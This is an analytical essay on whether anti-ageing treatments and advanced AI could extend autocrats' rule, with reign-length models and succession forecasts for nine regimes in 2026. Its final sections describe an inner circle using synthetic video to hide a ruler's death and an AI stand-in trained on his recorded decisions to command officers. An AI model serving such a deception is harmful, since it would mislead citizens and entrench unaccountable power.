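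Some scientists hope to replace brain tissue a little at a time with young cells that would take over the functions of the old ones. Nobody has shown that a person would keep his memories through this. A ruler with a young heart and a failing mind would be harder for his officials to replace than a dead one, because they would first have to agree that he was unfit.

### Drugs and blood treatments

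As people age, they accumulate *senescent cells*, which have stopped working properly and release inflammatory signals that affect nearby cells. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* lists clearing these cells among the methods that have extended animals' lives. Drugs that clear them, called *senolytics*, have a much weaker record in people. In 2020 a senolytic from the American company Unity Biotechnology did no better than a placebo against knee arthritis.

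Other drugs act on metabolism and growth. The US National Institute on Aging runs a programme that tests the same compounds on mice in several laboratories, which makes chance results less likely. The drugs that lengthened the mice's lives include the transplant drug rapamycin and two diabetes drugs, acarbose and an SGLT2 inhibitor. In the Works in Progress discussion, Ben Southwood estimates that lowering blood sugar adds about 10% to a mouse's lifespan, and guesses that drugs of this kind might add 10 to 20%. Dattani doubts that their benefits would all add up, because some of the drugs act on the same pathways. Rapamycin also worked in mice that started it late in life, which is encouraging for an old ruler. But it can slow wound healing, and large doses suppress the immune system. Nobody has shown that any of these drugs makes healthy people live longer.

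Interest in young blood continued after Alexander Bogdanov's fatal experiment in 1928. Scientists later joined the circulations of old and young mice, and some of the old mice's tissues improved. The American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson replaced a litre of his plasma, the liquid part of blood, with plasma from his son. In October 2024 he had all his plasma removed and replaced with albumin, a blood protein, according to The Medical Republic's *Life expectancy won’t keep going up the way it has*. An experiment on one man cannot show whether either treatment works, especially when he is also trying many others. In a small trial published in 2025, plasma exchange lowered some laboratory estimates of people's biological age by a year or two. That is the best human result so far, but nobody knows whether lowering these estimates prolongs life.

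### What AI has contributed so far

AI has sped up parts of the search for treatments. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In July 2021 DeepMind released predictions for every protein in the human body. Researchers had spent about 50 years working out half of them by hand. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* attributes AlphaFold's success to a large store of clean data, a clear question and an easy way to check the answers, all of which are missing in the case of ageing.

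AI has also helped to find drug targets and design molecules. Insilico Medicine used it for both in developing rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. In a 71-patient trial, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by about 20 in those on a placebo. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences used a language model to redesign two of the proteins used in reprogramming. In laboratory dishes, the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of some reprogramming markers as the originals. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude now help with analysis and coordination in leading biology laboratories, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). Yet Transformer reported in 2026 that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market.

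### Amodei's compressed century

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He means AI that can direct a whole research programme, inventing methods and telling robots or people which experiments to run.

Amodei starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Scientists knew about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If millions of expert AI researchers worked on many such problems at once, Amodei thinks major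 discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. He doubts they could come 100 times as fast, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

Anthropic's CEO also suggests that human lifespans could double to 150. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his reasoning that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would be "on trend". At 150, people might reach "escape velocity", living long enough to benefit from each new treatment before they needed the next. He adds that there is no guarantee this is biologically possible.

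The trend only weakly supports a claim about old people, because much of the twentieth-century gain came from saving children. An American aged 65 could expect to live about 12 more years in 1900 and about 18 in 2000. Another century of progress at that rate, however compressed, would give an ageing ruler about six extra years. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing will need different methods from those that prevented early deaths, so his forecast depends on researchers finding new ones.

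### Olshansky's case against radical extension

Olshansky predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow even if medicine improved faster. In a 2024 study, he and his colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Improvement slowed in all of them except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Olshansky and his colleagues concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless somebody slows ageing itself.

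Past gains in life expectancy are hard to repeat because of the Gompertz law. Once few people die young, doctors must halve the remaining death rate at every age to add each further eight years.

Olshansky's condition matters because he also believes that scientists can modify ageing and wants them to try. The study uses past data, as the ageing researcher William Mair notes in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), and doctors had no proven treatment for ageing in those years. Blagosklonny (2021) argues in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that animals have no fixed maximum lifespan, since rapamycin, restricted diets and genetic changes can all extend it. Olshansky's data are therefore strong evidence that ordinary medicine will not keep a ruler alive to 120, but weak evidence about what a treatment for ageing could do. Amodei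 could be right about the speed of discovery and still be wrong about lifespans if ageing turns out to have too many separate causes.

### Waiting for people to age

Even if a treatment worked, proving it would take years. Suppose 1,000 people aged 74 take a drug that slows ageing to half speed and another 1,000 take a placebo. With the death rates used above, the drug would prevent about one death in the first year. After five years it would have prevented about 21 of the 221 deaths expected on the placebo, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The result would be clear only after about ten years, when the drug would have prevented 77 of 471 deaths.

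A treatment that gave people the bodies of 50-year-olds would be much easier to recognise. About 41 people in the placebo group would die in the first year, compared with five in the treated group. This supports Amodei's point that trials take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work. COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in about nine months.

But even a very effective drug can cause harm that appears years later, such as a slow-growing tumour. The ER-100 trial will follow its participants for up to five years, according to FindATrial's *ER-100 treatment for open-angle glaucoma and non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy*. Researchers would like to use *biomarkers*, measurements that predict a later outcome, instead of waiting for people to fall ill or die. AI could help find these biomarkers. To learn whether changing a biomarker lengthens life, however,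 researchers first need trials long enough to measure how long people live. Amodei himself notes that humanity might double its lifespan within his five to ten years without yet knowing it.

Faster science would deal with some objections better than others. It could find safer combinations of reprogramming genes, better ways to deliver them and pig organs that human bodies do not reject. It could also prove Olshansky's forecast wrong by producing a treatment for ageing, which he assumes will not arrive. Money and automation could make trials larger, which would reveal smaller benefits sooner. But researchers would still have to wait ten years to see a treatment's ten-year effects, and research on hearts and kidneys would not protect a ruler from dementia.

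### Why a ruler's position helps and hurts him

A ruler does not have to wait for a drug to be approved. His government can import an experimental one, build a private clinic and exempt his doctors from the usual rules. He could even order a secret trial on prisoners his own age. That would be a crime, and it would still take years because the prisoners would age at the normal rate.

Like earlier rulers, though, he may not be told that a treatment is failing. A frightened doctor might ignore an early symptom of cancer or report only the biomarkers that had improved. The ruler would get more reliable information from trials in countries where researchers can publish bad results, but he would have to wait as long as other patients for those trials to finish.

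At 74, taking an untested treatment may be riskier than waiting. Suppose a new therapy has a 20% chance of halving the ruler's risk of death at every age, which would give him about five extra years. On average, it would then add about one year to his life. If it could also kill him at once, he would risk losing the 11.2 years he can otherwise expect to live, so he should refuse it if the chance of immediate death is above about 9%.

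He could instead wait five years while other people test it, and take it only if it proved safe and effective. He would have a 22% chance of dying before then, and at 79 he would gain slightly less from it. Waiting would still gain him about two-thirds of a year of life on average, so he should take it now only if the chance of immediate death is below about 3%. No one could honestly promise a risk that low for a first attempt at rejuvenating the whole body.

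He could also lose office if a treatment made him ill without killing him, since supporters are more likely to desert a ruler who seems to be dying. He would have a strong reason to keep the treatment secret, but secrecy would leave even fewer doctors able to tell him it was going wrong.

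## Estimating how long rulers who do not age would stay in power

A ruler who stopped ageing would still have rivals, but Bryan Caplan told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2018 that if Stalin had found a way not to age, there was an 80% chance that he would still be ruling the Soviet Union. The podcast's next guest, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had modelled a world in which no authoritarian leader aged. He found that they would stay in power about four years longer than the existing average of about 12 years (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*).

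Caplan and Sandberg could both be right, because Caplan was talking about one exceptionally secure ruler and Sandberg about the average of many rulers, most of whom were never secure.

### What Sandberg's model estimates

Sandberg used a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive and political scientists use to study how long leaders stay in power. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, for instance, uses it to show that leaders who seized extra power while already in office generally lasted longer than those who took power in a coup.

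In a simple version with age as the only personal characteristic, a ruler's yearly risk of losing power is

*b*(*t*) × *r*^(age − 50)

where *b*(*t*) is the risk for a 50-year-old who has been in office for *t* years, and *r* is the factor by which each extra year of age multiplies it. The researcher estimates both from the data and does not have to assume in advance how *b* changes over time. If *r* were 1.03, an illustrative value, a ruler of 70 would face 1.8 times the risk of a 50-year-old who had been in office just as long. To model a world without ageing, the researcher stops the age term from rising once a ruler takes office, then calculates how long rulers last.

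Sandberg said that a ruler's risk of losing power starts high, falls as he gets rid of his competitors, stays low for a while and then slowly rises, partly because of age. He said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed and that most fall to the dangerous people around them.

Sandberg seems never to have published the analysis. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed both men, told Caplan that Sandberg had written a paper, but Sandberg described only "a little statistical model" he had been playing around with. Without a paper, nobody can check which leaders he counted or how wide the margin of error is.

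It is also unclear how he handled very long reigns. A Cox model can estimate *b*(*t*) only up to the longest reign in the data, and the longest-serving modern dictators have ruled for about half a century. Any average for rulers who do not age must either leave out later years or depend on a guess about them.

### Reproducing the four years

A much simpler model illustrates Sandberg's result. If a ruler's risk of losing power is the same every year, his average time in office is one divided by that risk. An average of 12 years implies a risk of about 8.3% a year, and an average of 16 implies 6.25%. The difference is a quarter of the higher risk, so ageing would account for one exit in four.

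Even this modest change makes very long reigns much more common. The share of rulers still in power after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/12) if the average reign is 12 years and *e*^(−*t*/16) if it is 16. The share rises from about 1.6% to 4.4% after 50 years, and eightfold, from 0.02% to 0.19%, after 100 years. The true increase would be larger, because assuming a constant risk leaves a few ageing rulers in power after a century, when all of them would be dead.

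In the same model, the gain would disappear if the end of ageing made coups, revolts and other removals only a third more common. The yearly risk of losing power would return to 8.3%, and the average time in power would return to 12 years.

### Rulers who are already secure

Rulers who have been in power for a long time are less likely to be overthrown than new ones, so the risk is not really constant. They are also the most likely to be removed by ageing. Half of the personalist rulers who ruled for at least twenty years and left power at 65 or older died in office. Removing half of a ruler's risk of losing power doubles the time he can expect to remain, while removing a quarter lengthens it by only a third.

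Some rulers may also be much safer than others from the start. Suppose nine out of ten unageing rulers last an average of ten years, and the rest an average of 70. The overall average is still 16 years, but many more rulers stay in power for a century than if all faced the same risk.

| Years since taking power | Still ruling if all face the same risk | Still ruling if one in ten is much safer |
|---|---|---|
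| 20 | 29% | 20% |
| 50 | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 0.19% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |

The philosopher and mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt made this objection to Sandberg in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. In his post *Against immortality?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022), he worried that an immortal dictator might have conquered the world and kept it forever. A commenter replied with Sandberg's figure of four years. Cotton-Barratt found it only somewhat reassuring, because he cared about "the tail of dictators having power for a long time" rather than the average. He doubted that the data would be rich enough to show whether 2% of dictators could work out how to hold their countries for 1,000 years or more.

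He was right about the data. If they did not age, that 2% of rulers would alone add at least 20 years to the average reign, five times Sandberg's whole effect. But while they still aged, they would look like any other dictator who ruled for decades and died of natural causes. A commenter on Howard's *Forever Leaders* (2024), a LessWrong forum post, argued similarly that not ageing would have done nothing for Bachir Gemayel, whom assassins killed in 1982 soon after he was elected president of Lebanon, but would probably have helped Stalin.

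### Whether Stalin would still be in power

Stalin would have needed a yearly risk of overthrow of about 0.34% to have an 80% chance of staying in power for the 65 years between his actual death in 1953 and Caplan's interview. His chance would have been under 2% at the 6.25% yearly risk of an average ruler who did not age.

Caplan thinks Stalin had worked out how to gain and keep absolute power. Nuclear weapons protected him from invasion, and anyone who criticised him expected to die. When Wiblin told him about Sandberg's result, Caplan said he did not see such turnover in truly totalitarian regimes. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him, but only after he had greatly relaxed the system.

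The record of totalitarian rulers is too short to show how long one who did not age would stay in power. Stalin, Mao and the three Kims have ruled for a total of about 130 years, counting Stalin from 1929, and nobody has overthrown any of them. The yearly risk of overthrow could therefore plausibly be between almost zero and about 2.3%. At 2.3%, Stalin would have had a 22% chance of still ruling in 2018 if he had not died in 1953. Adding Hitler and Pol Pot, who both lost power to foreign armies, gives two falls in roughly 146 years, and at that rate Stalin's chance would have been 41%. Caplan would object that neither Hitler nor Pol Pot had nuclear weapons. But the other five are on the list partly because they lasted, which makes such rulers look safer than they are.

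Stalin was also making new enemies at the end of his life. In October 1952 he denounced Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, two of his oldest colleagues, in front of the party's Central Committee. They had good reason to fear arrest, but many officials had feared it in the 1930s and failed to stop him. An 80% chance of staying in power for 65 years seems too high, since one mistake could have been fatal, but 2% is surely too low.

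### Heirs and rebels with nothing to wait for

These estimates assume that ending ageing would leave the other dangers unchanged. That is doubtful, since many people put up with an old ruler because they expect him to die. *Alternation through Death*, the study of ageing autocrats and rebellion, grew out of *Elderhood and compliance* (Magni Berton and Panel, 2014). The earlier paper examined 171 outbreaks of civil conflict in 149 countries between 1946 and 2001. In autocracies without a single ruling party, a military government or a royal house, the odds of an outbreak fell by roughly 3% for each year of the ruler's age. Magni Berton and Panel found no such effect in democracies, military regimes or one-party states, which they think have other ways to control or replace a leader.

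At that rate, an ageing ruler's odds of facing a rebellion at 75 are a little under half what they were at 50. A ruler known to have stopped ageing at 50 would get no such reduction. His opponents might even be more willing to fight than those of an ordinary 50-year-old, because they could not wait for him to die of old age.

Elites also use age to limit a ruler's power when choosing him. Since 1503 popes have been 64 on average when elected and have reigned for about ten years, which Magni Berton and Panel compare to a term limit. In a later review, *Gerontocracy in a comparative perspective* (Magni Berton and Panel, 2021), they conclude that the people who choose autocrats tend to prefer ageing candidates because their rule will be shorter. If an old candidate might rule for centuries, they would have to look for someone weak instead or insist on a fixed term.

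An heir would have even more reason to rebel. The 35-year-old son in the earlier example could wait because he expected to outlive his father by 25 years. If his father never aged but the son did, waiting would probably gain him nothing. Only his comfortable life as a prince, and perhaps affection, would keep him loyal.

Cautious supporters might become more loyal, however, because they tend to desert a ruler who seems to be dying, and a ruler who does not age would seldom seem to be. Ambitious officials would be more dangerous to him than to an ageing ruler, but effective secret police could probably deal with them. The end of ageing might well lengthen the reigns of secure rulers, therefore, and shorten those of insecure ones.

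### Policies fixed in one person's youth

If a ruler stays in power for a century, his opinions can shape policy for just as long. Stalin, born in 1878, formed his views under the tsars and during the civil war. In his last years, Soviet publications attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a false science. Soviet scientists rehabilitated it within a few years of his death. Caplan argues that Stalin personally mattered a great deal, because within weeks of his death the leadership made changes that people would previously have been shot for suggesting.

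The end of ageing could also make a whole society slower to change. Forethought's report on lock-in lists human immortality among several conditions that together might stabilise the world's values without anyone planning it, because new generations would no longer replace old ones. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Sandberg said that attempts to test the claim that science advances one funeral at a time had given mixed results, and that some scientific revolutions had persuaded existing scientists.

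Old leaders can change course too. Deng Xiaoping was 74 when China began its market reforms, though he had suffered under the policies he abandoned. To change course, a ruler who has been in charge throughout has to admit that his own policies failed, and his officials may not dare to tell him so. A treatment that made his brain younger might make him more open to new ideas, but his officials would still be as afraid to give him bad news.

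### What long reigns do to the economy

*The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2014) finds that economies tend to do worse the longer a dictator stays in power. Growth falls, inflation rises and institutions get worse, especially in young states and in Africa and the Near East. The study attributes this partly to people hiding the truth from the dictator and partly to power changing his personality. If so, a ruler who did not age would keep getting worse.

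In *The Dictator Effect*, an earlier working-paper version of the same study, Papaioannou and van Zanden suggested a different cause. A dictator who expects to be gone soon has less reason to care about the country's future income. The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A *stationary bandit*, who will rob the same people every year, does better if he leaves them enough to invest, while a *roving bandit* takes everything and moves on. On this theory, an old dictator starts to behave like a roving bandit, and a treatment for ageing would prevent that change.

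Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's *No Country for Old Men* supports this second explanation. In their model, growth falls when a dictator's *time horizon*, the period he expects to remain in power, shortens because he is more likely to die or lose office. They found the predicted pattern among dictators from 116 countries, even after allowing for time in office. It is hard to be sure which cause matters more, because a dictator's age and time in office increase together.

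Growth rates are also a poor measure of how well a leader rules. Easterly and Pennings calculate in *Shrinking dictators* that average growth during a leader's tenure is mostly uninformative about what the leader contributed, even if leaders do affect growth.

### Whether a longer horizon would bring restraint

A ruler who expects to be in office for centuries might take better care of the climate, the soil and the schools. But how long he can expect to stay depends on his risk of losing power as well as his health. With the constant risks used above, his chance of still being in office when a 30-year project produces its benefits would rise only from 8% to 15% if he stopped ageing. For one of the much safer rulers in the table, the chance without ageing would be 65%. The rulers with the strongest new reason to plan ahead would therefore be those who are hardest to remove if they plan badly.

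In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) answer "probably not". They combined several indicators, including the priority that governments gave to health, education and other public goods, for more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. Democracies scored higher on average in every decade. Some autocracies grew very fast, but few did unusually well on these wider measures, which suggests that their rulers wanted growth for their own purposes. Millemaci and colleagues also cite the economist James Robinson's objection that secure property rights and the rule of law threaten a dictator's power. A dictator who expected to rule for a long time would gain more from making the country rich, but would also risk losing more by allowing the institutions needed to do so.

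Not ageing could also change how a ruler thinks about danger. Suppose a war carries a 5% chance of removing him from office. If he expects 12 more years in power, the war shortens his expected rule by about seven months, but if he expects 70, it shortens it by three and a half years. He should therefore be more reluctant to fight if he does not age. By the same calculation, he has more to gain by imprisoning a general who has a 5% chance of plotting against him. A rational ruler would worry less about accidents than about coups. If his risk of accidental death is that of a young adult, say one in 2,000 a year, he is much less likely to die in an accident than to lose power in a coup, even if he is one of the safest rulers.

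There is little direct evidence on how a ruler who does not age would behave. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, mainly because they live longer and have become harder to remove. Nyrup links this rise to lower economic growth, more repression and more international conflict. But all those dictators were ageing, so some of the harm may come from failing health or short time horizons, which a treatment that stopped ageing would remove.

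### Who else would get the treatment

A ruler could try to keep his supporters loyal by giving anti-aging treatment only to them. Suppose an official of 60 would live another 20 years without the treatment and 60 years with it, and has a 20% chance of keeping his post and his treatment under a new leader. The ruler's fall would then shorten the official's life by 32 years on average (80% of the extra 40), which would give the ruler a stronger hold over his officials than all but a few autocrats have had.

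This works only if patients need repeated doses. An official who needed only one injection would owe the ruler gratitude but would no longer depend on him. A rival could also promise to keep the clinics open and treat everyone, and if officials believed him, the 32 years would fall to zero. The doctors and engineers who ran the clinics would become powerful too, and the ruler would need them as much as his officials did.

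If the whole elite stopped ageing, younger officers would have fewer chances of promotion. An army with 100 generals who each serve for ten years has ten vacancies a year. If they each served for 40 years, it would have two or three. Frustrated colonels have led many coups. If the ruler kept the treatment for himself, his generals would retire as they do now, but they would see that he was not ageing as they were.

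Ordinary people would probably resent being refused a cure for ageing far more than they resent the elite's villas. Treating them would also make economic sense because, as Sandberg points out, healthier old people pay more taxes and spend less time in hospital. A ruler might therefore do best to offer the treatment widely, take credit for it and withhold it from known opponents, although withholding it would give those opponents less to lose by rebelling.

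### Whether the danger justifies withholding a cure

Defenders of life extension argue that the fear of immortal dictators is a poor reason to let everyone else die. *Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, published by the advocacy site Lifespan.io, imagines that everyone is born with a slow, always fatal disease, and asks whether you would oppose developing a cure so that one evil dictator would eventually die. Sandberg puts deaths from age-related conditions at 100,000 a day. At that rate, about 7.3 billion people would die during a 200-year wait for safer politics.

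In the comments on Cotton-Barratt's post, Matt Brooks argued that this harm far outweighed what he considered a very small risk of permanent tyranny. He added that life extension would also preserve great scientists and reformers, who cooperate better than dictators and are less likely to die violently. Cotton-Barratt replied that dictators would attack those people, as he thought had happened in China's Cultural Revolution. Lukas Gloor argued that people without scruples find it easier to take power, and that destroying things is easier than building them. Another commenter objected that permanent tyranny could also lead to the loss of billions of lives.

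Cotton-Barratt's position is less absolute than his title suggests. He would gladly raise life expectancy by 50%, but would hesitate to multiply it by 100. He thinks an ideal society would have immortality, but tentatively doubts that it would improve the present one. Much of his disagreement with Brooks is about how likely one dictator is to take over the whole world, which matters because a tyrant who controls only one country still has foreign enemies.

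Sandberg proposes term limits, perhaps barring anyone from holding the same job for more than a century. In his data, democratic leaders generally leave after one or two terms. But a commenter on Howard's post pointed out that dictators routinely ignore or nullify legal limits. China removed its two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Putin could stay in office until 2036. A term limit constrains an autocrat only if people with power of their own want his job to become vacant. Ambitious insiders would want that more if he were never going to die, so they might fight harder to keep an existing limit. They would be much less likely to impose a new one on a ruler who had been in office for decades.

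Withholding the treatment might not stop the most worrying rulers from getting it. If democracies banned the research, progress would slow, but an autocrat could continue the work in his own laboratories and keep the results for himself and his supporters.

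## Dating the coming successions against forecasts of advanced AI

A ruler can benefit from a cure for ageing, or from an AI stand-in he has tested himself, only if he lives until somebody builds it. Several of today's autocrats are over 80 and probably will not live that long, while others are in their early forties and have plenty of time.

### Nine autocracies in December 2026

| Country | Ruler and age | Years in power | Heir, or rule if he dies | Next formal decision |
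|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Vladimir Putin, 74 | 27 | No heir; the prime minister acts until an election | Presidential election, 2030 |
| China | Xi Jinping, 73 | 14 | No heir; party leaders choose | Party congress, second half of 2027 |
| Belarus | Alexander Lukashenko, 72 | 32 | No heir; the head of the upper house acts until an election | Presidential election, 2030 |
| Egypt | Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, 72 | 13 | No heir; the speaker of parliament acts until an election | End of his term, 2030 |
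| Cameroon | Paul Biya, 93 | 44 | A vice-president would finish his term, but the post is empty | Choice of a vice-president, no deadline |
| Uganda | Yoweri Museveni, 82 | 40 | The vice-president acts until an election; his son Muhoozi is a contender | Presidential election, 2031 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Teodoro Obiang, 84 | 47 | His son Teodorín, the vice-president | Presidential election, 2029 |
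| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, about 42 | Almost 15 | No declared heir; his daughter Ju Ae is a possible one | Party congress, about 2031 |
| Saudi Arabia | King Salman, 90 | Almost 12 | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, 41 | Choice of a new crown prince when the king dies |

Only Equatorial Guinea and Saudi Arabia have a clear heir who already holds the post that would make him ruler.

If Putin died, Russia's prime minister would take over and hold an election within ninety days. FPRI's *Russia After Putin* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, points out that this would give the Kremlin's factions very little time to agree on a new leader. Putin has kept each faction too weak to win alone and too suspicious to work with the others. The caretaker would also be weak, and Petrov (2026) writes in *There's a New Generation Rising in the Kremlin* that a recent reshuffle sharply reduced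 the power of the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin. He also argues that Putin has been replacing ageing associates with younger men since 2024, among them his former adjutant Alexei Dyumin. A talk show on Radio Free Europe's Russian service described the plan as preparing a circle of trusted people rather than a single successor.

Xi will be 74 at the next party congress. *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reports that the Central Committee has set it for the second half of 2027 and that most observers expect him to win a fourth term there. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) quotes researchers at the Asia Society who think he faces the crown prince problem, in which naming an heir would empower a subordinate he could not fully control or predict. Another analyst suggests watching Ding Xuexiang,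 a vice-premier aged 64, but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has picked him. Purges have left only Xi and one general on the seven-member commission that commands the armed forces, so if Xi died this winter, it would be unclear who could speak for the army.

In Belarus, Lukashenko's health seems to be declining. *The state as a family business?* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, interprets his vague remarks about successors as a way to hide his fear of setting a clear procedure. In November he told a French magazine that the people would elect the next president, according to *Lukashenko on his successor as President*, from the Belarusian state outlet SB News. He also denied preparing any of his three sons for the job, *Vedomosti* reported, though he would have good reason to deny it even if it were true.

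Sisi said in October that he would leave office in 2030 and would not change the constitution to stay, according to Reuters' *Egypt's Sisi says his presidency will end in 2030* (2026). He also outlined a plan to prepare future leaders. His promise is less convincing because Egypt amended the constitution in 2019 to let him have a third term.

A Cameroonian law of April 2026 lets Biya appoint and dismiss a vice-president, who would take over if Biya died, resigned or became permanently incapable, according to EconoTimes' *Cameroon’s Law Gives Biya Choice Over Vice President and Succession* (2026). Seven months later the post was still empty, according to allAfrica's *Cameroun* (2026). The Rio Times' *Cameroon Succession Rules* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about what would happen if Biya died before filling it. The contest to succeed him has already begun. While Biya was in Switzerland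 in July, supporters of his wife, Chantal, quarrelled among themselves and his own clan rallied around his son Franck, according to Africa Intelligence's *Speculation surrounding Paul Biya ignites succession battle* (2026).

### The odds of living to a given date

Suppose that a ruler of 74 has a 4% yearly risk of death, which is close to the average for American men of that age. Under the Gompertz law, this risk doubles every eight years. His chance of surviving for *t* years is then

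*e*^(−0.46 × (2^(*t*/8) − 1))

where 0.46 is the starting risk of 0.04, multiplied by 8 and divided by the natural logarithm of 2. For ten years, 2^(10/8) is 2.38, so the exponent is about −0.64 and the chance is 53%. The table gives his chances from December 2026, along with those of three other illustrative rulers.

| Ruler | To the end of 2030 | Five years | Ten years | To the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
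| Aged 74 | 83% | 78% | 53% | 34% |
| Aged 74, risk halved by better care | 91% | 88% | 73% | 58% |
| Aged 74, risk tripled by a hidden illness | 56% | 47% | 15% | 4% |
| Aged 42 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 93% |

Better health care makes more difference over fourteen years than over four, because few 74-year-old rulers would die by 2030 even without it. FPRI notes that Putin has better health care than most Russian men and takes extreme precautions against infection. But Russian men his age die at a higher rate than American men, so the 4% may already account for some of his advantages.

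A rumour of illness should change the estimate much less than a confirmed diagnosis. If there is a 10% chance that a ruler has an illness that triples his risk of death, his chance of living to the end of 2040 falls only from 34% to 31%.

As a rough forecast, the same curve implies that between two and three of the eight men over 70 in the first table would die by the end of 2030, and about six by the end of 2040. Most of the deaths by 2030 would be among Biya, King Salman, Obiang and Museveni. At least one succession in these countries is therefore very likely before 2031, even though each of the younger men will probably live that long.

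A ruler can also lose power without dying. If we assume, for illustration, a 3% yearly chance of removal by other means, the 74-year-old's chance of still ruling at the end of 2040 falls from 34% to 22%, and the 42-year-old's from 93% to 61%. At that rate, Kim Jong Un and Mohammed bin Salman are much more likely to lose power to rivals by then than to die in office.

### When advanced AI might arrive

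The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November 2026 that he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. Later in November, the researcher Ege Erdil said he thought full automation was as likely to come before 2040 as after it.

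Their dates are for slightly different things. An AI could outperform every biologist and strategist before robots could replace every soldier, nurse and mechanic, so the two views are compatible. But Patel and Erdil do disagree about the pace of progress. Erdil saw only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Published forecasting models also give a wide range of dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors model used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power training a transformative AI would take, and when someone could afford it. Her median was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extrapolates from the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete and accounts for AI speeding up its own development. Its December 2025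 model, which predates most of the progress that changed Patel's mind, put the full automation of coding around the early 2030s. Automating coding is a narrower milestone than Patel's or Erdil's, and it would not by itself provide a ruler with doctors or soldiers.

If advanced AI were equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2040, the 74-year-old would have a 58% chance of living to see it, the average of 83% for 2030 and 34% for 2040. His chances depend heavily on the forecast, since he would probably live to see it if Patel is right but probably not if it comes as late as Erdil's median.

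### Why each remedy has its own date

An inner circle that wants to hide a ruler's death can already use synthetic video. An AI stand-in that officers would trust needs better models than today's, and the ruler would need time to test it and get his officials used to obeying it. Even if an AI matched the best experts by 2030, it might still have very little information about what he would do in a mutiny.

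A treatment for ageing would probably take longer still, because even the five to ten years of accelerated progress in biology that Amodei predicts would start only once powerful AI existed. The table adds an illustrative five years for testing a stand-in and ten for developing and proving a treatment.

| Remedy | Ready if advanced AI comes in 2030 | Chance a 74-year-old is alive | Ready if it comes in 2040 | Chance a 74-year-old is alive |
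|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic video | Now | 100% | Now | 100% |
| Tested stand-in | 2035 | 58% | 2045 | 14% |
| Proven treatment for ageing | 2040 | 34% | 2050 | 4% |

The delays could be shorter. Researchers might need less time to prove a treatment that made old people biologically younger than one that only slowed ageing. A ruler could also start preparing for an AI stand-in now by secretly recording his decisions and the reasons for them. As soon as a later model was ready, it could be tested on hundreds of those decisions, which it could not have learned from published histories. The ruler would still need time to win over his officers.

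If the regime needed machines to replace officers who would not obey the stand-in, Erdil's date for full automation would matter more than Patel's date for expert ability. However, the ruler might be able to automate his palace guard years before either date.

The forecast dates apply to the countries that develop the technology. Cameroon or Belarus would probably have to import an AI stand-in, and a foreign supplier that controlled the AI's updates would be another custodian. A treatment for ageing would be easier to import, since a few doctors could give it to one man.

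### Which comes first

Whether a ruler dies before, during or after the arrival of advanced AI affects who gets to use it. The table assumes this arrival takes five years, starting at the end of either 2030 or 2040. It uses the same death rates and ignores coups and retirement. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Age in December 2026 | Five-year change begins | Dies before it | Dies during it | Outlives it |
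|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2030 | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| 42 | 2040 | 7% | 5% | 89% |
| 74 | 2030 | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| 74 | 2040 | 66% | 19% | 14% |
| 82 | 2030 | 32% | 35% | 34% |
| 82 | 2040 | 89% | 9% | 2% |

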